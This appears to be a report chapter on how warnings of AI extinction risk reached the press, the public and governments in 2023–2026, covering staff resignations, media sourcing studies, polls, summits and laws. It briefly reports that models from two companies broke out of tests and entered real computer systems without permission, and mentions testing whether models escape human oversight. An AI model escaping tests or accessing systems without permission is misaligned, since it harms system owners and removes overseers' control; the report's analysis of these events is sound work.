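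Resignations are difficult to explain as marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. These resignations show that some insiders believe the danger is real even when saying so could lose them money, but they don't prove that the people who leave are right or that executives who stay are insincere.

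### Whether worried staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, calling on safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio does not sell a frontier model, but he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI and might hire some of the people who leave.

The argument for leaving is strongest for people who make models more capable. Their work speeds up the race even if they dislike it, and their presence helps their company look responsible. Anyone who stays also has a growing financial reason to think well of their employer, especially since Anthropic sold shares to the public.

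Amodei thinks good people can do more from inside the industry, and he calls his strategy the "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to better safety is not worth it if even the leader's safety is inadequate.

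If Amodei is right that companies compete for principled staff, those staff could also pressure companies by refusing to work for any of them. But a company has no reason to compete for someone who would never accept a job there, and it may replace a worried safety researcher with a less worried one. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He publicly agreed with Coxon's warning but did not leave. Staying lets him work on the problem with access to the newest models. He can also report what he sees, if the company allows it or he is willing to break its rules.

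People who leave an AI company can also make the race worse. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 as a more cautious company, and it became OpenAI's strongest competitor. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He moved to Anthropic and later signed *Pacing the Frontier* while working there. His move may have helped the more careful of the two companies, but both kept competing.

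Staff face a coordination problem like their employers', on a smaller scale. A researcher who quits alone gives up a salary and some influence, and the company hires a replacement. If hundreds of senior researchers left together, no company could replace them quickly. Researchers could pledge to leave on the condition that enough colleagues do the same, just as companies could agree to slow down only if their rivals did. The 1,171 people who signed in July did not make their signatures conditional in this way.

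## How positions reach the press, the public and governments

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 got a faster response from politicians than 1,171 signatures had in July. Coxon was 27 and junior to several people who had already given much the same warning. Within a week, two senators, the Speaker of the House and the president had spoken about the danger.

An expert's position tends to become prominent when a famous person holds it, when it can be put as a number or a short sentence, when an event seems to confirm it, or when an official repeats it. The extinction statement became prominent because three chief executives signed it, and AI Impacts' survey because of its 5% median. Of the four, only an event that seems to confirm the position is evidence about the danger itself, and it may support a much weaker claim than the one it publicises, as the Hugging Face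 break-in did.

### Whose voices the news carries

British journalists writing about AI have quoted the technology industry more than any other group. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* covers eight months of reporting in six news outlets in 2018. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives.

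Many of the academics in the news have industry ties too. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often, up to September 2019, 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten scholars got at least 70% of the mentions and more than half got none. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Citations didn't predict mentions. Fame may partly explain the ties, since companies like to hire well-known people. But journalists interviewed for the study also described habits that keep the circle of sources small. On deadline they go back to people who have given them a good quote before, and some reuse quotes from other outlets.

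*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a similar pattern in The New York Times between January and March 2024. People from commercial technology companies made up 67% of those quoted, and people from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned. Reporters called company employees "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". A story about a company has to quote the company, so part of the imbalance comes from the choice of stories. Still, reporters already call executives for comment, so an executive who warns about AI has an advantage over a critic.

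In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse. Another 20.0% fell into a category that combines loss of control with everyday failures such as a chatbot's weak guardrails, so the share for loss of control alone must be smaller. In this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and left-leaning ones about unreliable products. These figures are evidence against the complaint that doomsday stories had pushed everything else out of the news, although counting articles gives equal weight to a front-page story and a short item on an inside page.

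A few persistent writers can also keep a position in the news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that politicians and people from NGOs never wrote about long-term risk in Swedish opinion articles. Computer scientists wrote none of the articles about it. Academics in mathematics, economics and philosophy wrote most of them, and one mathematician wrote four.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared nearly 9,000 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a lesson about caution. The gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, but that adjustment may remove too much, because an article can be negative because it warns about AI. North American articles about AI were also less likely to be negative than articles mainly about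 other subjects (33.1% against 40.8%), at least until September 2024, when the sample ends.

### September 2026, day by day

Coxon published seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". News reports widely repeated that phrase. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) also set out his more specific argument. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

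On Wednesday Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Reporters could now quote a probability from a named senior employee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before his shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. The OECD's incident monitor, an automated database of AI accidents and hazards, logged the event under *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although it did not involve any action by an AI system.

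Coverage also exaggerated the size of the audience. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The count was over 150 million on Thursday, according to Fortune (2026), and 169 million on Sunday, so nearly nine tenths of those views came in the first two days.

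By Thursday Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was preparing a briefing for senators, and in Britain a former Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. On Saturday Amodei published his essay on pacing and said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Altman backed the essay that day. He also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Reporters asked President Trump about the issue on Sunday, and on Monday he called the whole thing a hoax. By the following Friday four subscribers to AI services had sued to stop the slowdown.

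The order of events doesn't prove that each one caused the next. Amodei's essay was long and detailed, so he may have started it before Coxon resigned. OpenAI had published its own proposals a few days earlier.

### Why this warning spread and earlier ones did not

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar departures or group statements since 2023. Three of the resignations have view counts:

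| Resignation | Speaker | Phrase | Recent events | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work | Safety behind "shiny products" | Altman's dismissal and return | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team | "The world is in peril" | Opinion turning against data centres | About 1 million in two days |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic | "Gambling with our lives" | Models from two companies broke out of tests | Over 150 million in two days |

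Fame can't explain the difference, since Leike was better known than Coxon, and neither can a quotable phrase, since both had one. But only Coxon had Hubinger's number, and he posted weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had got into real computer systems without permission. Huamani mentions those incidents early in her report. A reader who might have dismissed the warning as speculation in 2024 could now connect it with real events.

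Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Polls in February and March 2026 found that most Americans had turned against them, and by September people were blaming the industry for electricity prices. Texas and Pennsylvania, whose governors had once welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them over the summer. People who already disliked AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. This explanation is plausible, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of public anger, the summer's incidents, Hubinger's reply and luck in how X's algorithm ranked posts.

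Luck could matter a great deal because people copy each other. Lichtenberg cites the economic theory of information cascades, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose each person privately judges whether a warning is true and is right two thirds of the time, so that one judgement shifts the odds by a factor of two. The first two people endorse the warning. A third person privately thinks it is false, but sees two judgements in favour and only one against:

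$$2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$$

The odds are still two to one that the warning is true, so the third person endorses it too, and so does everybody after that. A thousand endorsements then contain no more information than the first two. If the warning is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two are both mistaken. A cascade can spread a true warning just as well as a false one, so 169 million views are almost no evidence of whether Coxon is right. The support from Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers is better evidence, because they could draw on their own knowledge of the company.

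### How p(doom) reached a mass audience

Researchers had exchanged probabilities of catastrophe for years before most people heard of the practice. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained it to a general audience on 9 September, listing Hinton's 10–20%, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", while Hinton's was for extinction, but a short list makes them look directly comparable.

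Axios also explained that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while other people hear it as they would a safety warning about an aircraft. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The public's reading has some merit. If Hubinger meant what he wrote, uncertainty doesn't make a 10% risk acceptable, and the people affected haven't chosen to take it. But estimates of aircraft risk draw on data from millions of flights, and The Next Web pointed out that a personal estimate about an unprecedented event is not a measurement.

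Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or clever marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither explanation fits well with his public statement that his employer had no plan. Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. In Entman's terms, Coxon had supplied a problem, a cause and a moral judgement but no remedy, and Amodei, Sanders and Trump each proposed one within days.

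### What the polls show

Polls find that most Americans are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

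Public worry about AI predates Coxon. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The rise from 61% to 73% may be real, or it may come from the wording, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about a threat without agreeing that it exists.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life, which makes its results easier to compare. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The rise came after the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, any of which could have contributed. Later warnings, including Leike's, had no visible effect on the share. None of these polls compares opinion just before Coxon's posts with opinion just after them.

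Not all of the 64% who think AI is developing too fast fear extinction, either. Lichtenberg cites another poll in which 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices, and someone worried only about their electricity bill could give AP-NORC the same answer as Hubinger. A politician can safely conclude that voters would welcome some restraint, but it is less clear which kind, or how many would still want it if it raised prices or delayed a medicine.

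### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics such as Gebru and Kayser-Bril say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it has that effect on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited people through a paid survey platform, allowed nobody to take part twice, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

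Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

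The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The *p*-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Earlier study | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.25 (*p* = 0.01) |
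| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

People who read about extinction were afterward more worried about it and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception was the May result for impact, where concern fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated more statements. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

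This is good evidence against the idea that one worry replaces another, but weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away.

It also leaves untested the critics' more important claim, that attention to superintelligence draws institutions away from documented harms. A person can worry about both, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Time a committee spends on superintelligence is unavailable for automated welfare decisions, even if every member cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible, and it treats the effect on funding,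 expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in the critics' argument, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. More investment also may not reduce attention to present harms, because as more people use AI, more people complain about it. Testing the claim would require counting hearings, bills, inspectors and grants on each subject before and after the warnings of 2023, and comparing them with what would have happened without the warnings. That comparison is hard to make because every government was reacting to ChatGPT at the same time.

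### From one sentence to four summits

Officials quickly took up the extinction frame in 2023. Kayser-Bril points out that earlier papers on AI risk from the American government and the European Commission did not mention the collapse of society. On 13 September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House and Downing Street were discussing the same risk in the months before Britain's summit.

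That summit, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain invited the kinds of people the press usually quotes. In the official photograph, reprinted by ABC News, eight political leaders and senior officials sit in front of 16 other people. Ten of the 16 worked for technology companies, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. One, Amba Kak, was from the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on present harms.

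*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated, though it wouldn't rule out a catastrophe. The committee said these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The article also objects that the extinction frame reflects the fears of rich countries. Its example of a more pressing harm is the disinformation that Kenya had suffered before language models arrived.

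The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. It was the work of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The report recommends no policies and gives no single estimate of how likely loss of control is, although Bengio has strong opinions on the subject. It records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it moderately unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This gives ministers a fairer picture than any median could, but the lack of a number to put in a headline may be why far more people have heard of the 5% estimate.

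Later hosts dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. "Safety" refers to a problem, so replacing it with "action" or "impact" left the host freer to talk about investment, jobs and access to technology. In Paris the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

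The new names reflect a change in what governments wanted to discuss, but they are a poor guide to what officials do. The expert group led by Bengio published its first full report shortly before the Paris summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month as the summit, but in 2026 the institute's staff were still testing whether models escape human oversight.

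### Official responses in late 2026

Trump rejected the September warnings. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, and concluded that it was a hoax. He also wrote that the only safeguard needed was a "strong and smart" president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). Two weeks later he ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, argued, more conventionally, that a moratorium would give China the lead.

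David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. His argument is sound for one company acting alone, but it doesn't cover several companies agreeing to slow down together, which American antitrust law may forbid. Amodei had seen this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

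The suit filed on 18 September shows that he had reason to worry. Four subscribers claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of what they pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers cite the July staff statement and the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lawyer used the executives' own warning to argue against an agreement, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful for-profit companies control its safety. Public expressions of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against joint talks until the government permits them.

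Trump's diplomacy was milder than his posts. After he met Xi Jinping at a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, added that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. This kind of agreement demands little of either government, because each can say it keeps control of AI while building it as fast as it can.

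Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went furthest in adopting the language of the warnings. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. Months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that human control was its most popular principle. The phrase "human control" is too common to show who borrowed from whom, and the idea is popular partly because everybody from LeCun to Yudkowsky can agree with it.

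### When a frame becomes law

Officials often repeat a frame without changing any rule, and sometimes they change a rule while rejecting the frame.

| Who | Frame | Binding rules by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Extinction as a global priority | The AI Act's duties for the most capable models, already under negotiation |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | None by itself |
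| California, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk, defined in numbers | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Trump, September 2026 | The fears are a hoax | No new limits, though he had blocked two models in June |
| United States and China, November 2026 | Joint guardrails | None published |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Lasting human control | None; a British bill is to follow international principles |

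The US government, which dismissed the danger, took the most forceful action in the table. The White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks in June 2026 because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. Garekar explains that the White House had to use export control law because the United States has no federal law on AI safety. That same month, Trump signed an order that lets companies choose whether the government reviews their new models. Burnham, who shares the executives' fears, had no comparable power over a model when he spoke, and he did not ask Parliament for it.

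The European AI Act is the clearest case of wording from the debate entering law. The Bletchley declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Act's 110th recital, part of the preamble that explains its purpose, uses the same phrase and attributes it to international approaches. Recitals are not legally binding, but this one helps define the "systemic risks" that companies offering the most capable models must assess and reduce. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make training illegal. Von der Leyen's speech can't have prompted these duties, since the European Parliament had voted for rules on such models three months before she gave it.

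California's legislators had to define AI risk more exactly than open letters do. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Someone who sees no chance of extinction could still support the law, because an incident on this scale doesn't require superintelligence.
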